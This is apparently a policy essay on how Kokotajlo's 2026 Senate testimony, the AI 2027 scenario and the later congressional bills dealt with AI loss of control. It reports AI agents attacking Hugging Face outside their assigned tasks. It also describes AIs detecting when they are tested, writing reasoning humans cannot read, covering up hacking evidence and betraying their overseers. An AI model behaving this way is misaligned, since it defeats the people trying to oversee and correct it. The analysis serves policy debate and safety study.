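On 30 September, three weeks after Coxon resigned, Kokotajlo testified to Hawley's subcommittee at a hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks" (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Rogue AI*, 2026). He had five minutes to speak and mentioned neither AI 2027 nor China.

In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) began with the race between Anthropic and OpenAI. He said both companies plan to reach superintelligence by automating AI research. AIs already write almost all the code at such companies, and he guessed there was about a 50 percent chance that they would be doing the whole research process by the end of 2028. He then turned to the Hugging Face incident, in which agents knowingly acted outside their assigned tasks, even though they had been through some alignment training and had reasonable-looking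 scores on alignment tests.

Much of this follows the plot of AI 2027, but with real companies. Kokotajlo told the senators that about a thousand agents had attacked Hugging Face, and that companies with automated research would have swarms "hundreds of times larger". A swarm three hundred times larger would have 300,000 agents, the number of Agent-4 copies that OpenBrain runs in the scenario. He compared the humans in such a company to a board of directors who depend on the AIs to explain what is going on, much as OpenBrain's Oversight Committee depends on Agent-5.

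He gave three reasons misalignment will become harder to notice. AIs increasingly detect when people are testing them, so good behavior in a test reveals less about how they'll behave elsewhere. Researchers have been able to follow much of a model's thinking by reading the reasoning it writes out, but he thinks this is ending. And AIs are becoming good enough at hacking to cover up evidence of what they've done.

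A senator who heard this and later explained the problem well would have learned it from AI 2027's lead author, possibly without knowing the scenario existed. So from 2026 on, if a politician doesn't mention AI 2027, that is weaker evidence that its ideas never reached him.

Kokotajlo may have left China out of his talk to avoid giving senators a reason to hurry, or he may have run short of time. He also submitted written testimony, where witnesses often include more than they can say aloud, as Beall did with his treaty proposal in June 2025. The omission from the five-minute talk shows that Kokotajlo considered a danger from American companies most urgent.

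### A cut in research computing

One of Kokotajlo's two recommendations was much more openness. He complained that METR had been allowed to investigate only one of several incidents, with six days on the premises. He compared this to investigating a worker's death at Jurassic Park and being forbidden to ask about the other dinosaurs.

He also recommended moving computing power away from AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half their compute for it, and suggested cutting that to, for example, 10 percent. The rest could go to safety research, useful products and lower prices. A company that did this would have a fifth as much research compute as before, but the effect would wear off unless the limit became tighter. If the company's total compute doubled every year, 10 percent of it would match today's research compute after about two years and four months.

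He also said that if a promise to slow down is real, the trend toward automated research at both companies should bend downward. Politicians can check this without reading any scenario, as long as the companies publish honest measurements.

But a skeptical senator would notice that, unless China joined, the proposal could leave the leading American company with less compute for research than its Chinese rival. In AI 2027, OpenBrain holds 20 percent of the world's AI compute in August 2027 and DeepCent holds 10 percent. If OpenBrain used a tenth of its share for research and DeepCent used half, OpenBrain would have 2 percent of the world's compute on research and DeepCent would have 5 percent. All American companies together would still be slightly ahead, with 7 percent, but they don't pool their research. These figures come from a story, and the real American advantage may be larger. Still,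 anyone who wanted to slow American research this much would need either a deal with China or a good reason to think that falling behind wouldn't matter.

### China comes back in

The senators raised China themselves. Kokotajlo's description of putting "AIs in charge of making the AIs that make the AIs" led to a debate about whether stricter safeguards would let China get ahead, as Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place". Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Vance had raised the same objection in Rome, but with less certainty. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, repeatedly said the Chinese Communist Party wants to destroy the American way of life, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability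 for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

The lawmakers heard a description of two American companies racing each other and responded by talking about the race against China. A more careful scenario in 2025 probably wouldn't have prevented this, since Kokotajlo's statement contained no dramatic story about China and they raised the subject anyway.

Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, challenged the assumption. He doubted that a country that severely restricts the internet was "just going to allow AI rogue agents to go crazy" in its controlled economy. This is a good point about AI products the Chinese public might use, but it is less convincing about research, because Beijing could keep rogue agents away from the public and still push its own laboratories hard. In AI 2027, the government also wants to control its AI, but the AI betrays it.

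Gallego then asked Hobbhahn, who runs the testing group Apollo Research, how long it would be before AIs communicated in a form that people couldn't clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied. Researchers had already seen one OpenAI model reason in text that was only partly English and that they couldn't fully understand. The plot of AI 2027 relies on something similar. Few members had asked anything so specific about how people might lose track of an AI, and Gallego had probably just heard Kokotajlo describe the problem.

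Hawley kept returning to liability. He argued that an AI agent is a product and that a company that makes a reckless product should pay for the harm. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, agreed that product liability could apply, but pointed out that hacking laws usually depend on human intent. Liability, like Vance's wish to hold companies accountable, would come too late if an AI had already taken over. The hearing ended without agreement on next steps, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Akshaya Krishnan, 2026).

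Outside the hearing, House Speaker Mike Johnson repeated the competition message, saying that if Congress held an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". Casar answered that America is in a car heading for a cliff and that "if you win the race, you fall off the edge of the cliff", according to MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*. He wanted an American pause together with a treaty that both sides could verify.

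Casar also argued that an American pause would slow China down, because Chinese developers train their models on American ones. Toner's testimony supports the premise, since she found strong evidence that some Chinese companies do this. But a pause would slow China only to the extent that China depends on copying. If a four-month American pause halved the speed of Chinese progress, China would gain two months instead of four, which would still use up OpenBrain's whole lead in AI 2027.

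### Three bills, three dangers

Lawmakers who agreed that AI was dangerous wrote quite different laws. The table compares the three best-known proposals and shows whether each would apply to an AI like Agent-4 before it leaves the company.

| Bill | Danger it mainly addresses | Would it reach Agent-4? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | AI that people can't control | Yes, during development |
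| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | A system that is already causing serious harm | The company could shut it down, but the government could order this only after certain catastrophes |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Catastrophic risks that a company misses or ignores | Yes, if auditors or officials recognized the risk in time |

Sanders's proposed ban is closest to the loss-of-control warning. Boston 25 News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reports that the bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence, pause work on the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and set penalties of up to 20 years in prison. Sanders asked whether people really want a superintelligence that "could act independently of human control".

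What the bill would ban depends heavily on how it defines superintelligence. Crowell & Moring list the ability to accelerate AI research among several criteria. If that alone were enough, the ban would cover even Agent-1. If a system had to meet every criterion, including the ability to keep running when someone tries to shut it down, regulators might not learn that it qualified until they had tried to stop it and failed.

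Lieu and Moran's bill would require companies to keep a working way to shut their systems down. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's people could still have shut Agent-4 down in October 2027, but in the race ending six of the ten committee members chose not to. A way to shut systems down is necessary, but the bill would help most in an obvious emergency, when hardly anyone would argue against using it.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the June draft. The draft would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and undergo audits twice a year, with fines of up to $1 million a day, as Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) explain in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. It would also have put a three-year block on state laws about how companies develop AI, which many safety advocates disliked. The bill introduced in July would let the commerce secretary suspend development or internal use of a model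 that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", so it deals with AI that a company never releases more directly than most proposals do.

Audits held twice a year could come too late in a fast takeoff. An auditor at OpenBrain might see Agent-3 in March and find Agent-4 already in charge of research in September. Hobbhahn's proposal at the hearing, to have outside evaluators test models throughout development, would suit a fast takeoff better.

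In mid-September, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were pressing for a vote on a fourth bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). It would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries, and damage to civil liberties and jobs, so members can support the bill for very different reasons.

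### Could AI 2027 have prepared them?

AI 2027 may have mattered less directly, by helping people understand later events. To someone who hasn't thought about misalignment, agents that break into a company might look like a security failure or a faulty product, which is mostly how Hawley treated them. A reader of AI 2027 would be quicker to suspect that training had rewarded success more than obedience, and to ask what happens when the same agents design their successors.

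Cruz's reaction shows that an old warning can work like this. When he read Coxon's thread, he immediately thought of Musk's answer from the year before. But that warning was a number given on a podcast, not a scenario.

AI 2027 may also have reached lawmakers through Coxon himself. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that "we're on track for a lot of the most aggressive of these scenarios", in which things could be out of control by the end of 2027, the same date AI 2027 gives for losing control. If he had AI 2027 in mind, his resignation and the scenario aren't really rival explanations. But he had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic and could easily have reached that date himself.

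Documents from congressional offices would be better evidence. If a staff memo from before July used AI 2027 to explain misalignment, and the office consulted it again after the Hugging Face incident, that would show that the scenario helped the office understand the incident. Hawley's staff could also explain why they invited Kokotajlo. He introduced himself to the senators as a former OpenAI forecaster, and that background might have been enough reason to invite him.

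Researchers could also compare members who had read AI 2027 with members who hadn't. Suppose 50 of the 535 had read it, and 20 of those (40 percent) called for action that September, compared with 49 of the other 485 (about 10 percent). The scenario may not explain that gap, because people who read AI scenarios tend to care about AI already. A fairer comparison would use members of the same party and committee who had taken similar positions before April 2025. If the readers in that group called for action more often and also asked better questions, about training or about AIs building AIs, the case that the scenario influenced them would be fairly strong. If the others understood the incident just as well, the scenario probably added little.

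### After the election

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her new version would require companies to disclose and audit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Ro Khanna, who had asked at the June 2025 hearing about mandatory checks, planned a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until safeguards were in place.

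Nathaniel Moran, the one member who raised automated research at that hearing, has also moved, but only partway. He sponsored the kill switch bill with Lieu, but he also wrote, after Coxon resigned, that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for prudent policy. By the end of November he was a co-chair of a new House caucus on AI safety and innovation. The caucus has more than two dozen members and aims to curb AI's dangers without giving up American leadership.

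None of the three bills has become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. The Senate did vote on AI on 9 November, by 73 to 25, but only to advance a bill about permits and electricity costs for data centers. Tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China have the best chance of passing before the new Congress arrives. Johnson and Jeffries both want to add them to the annual defense bill.
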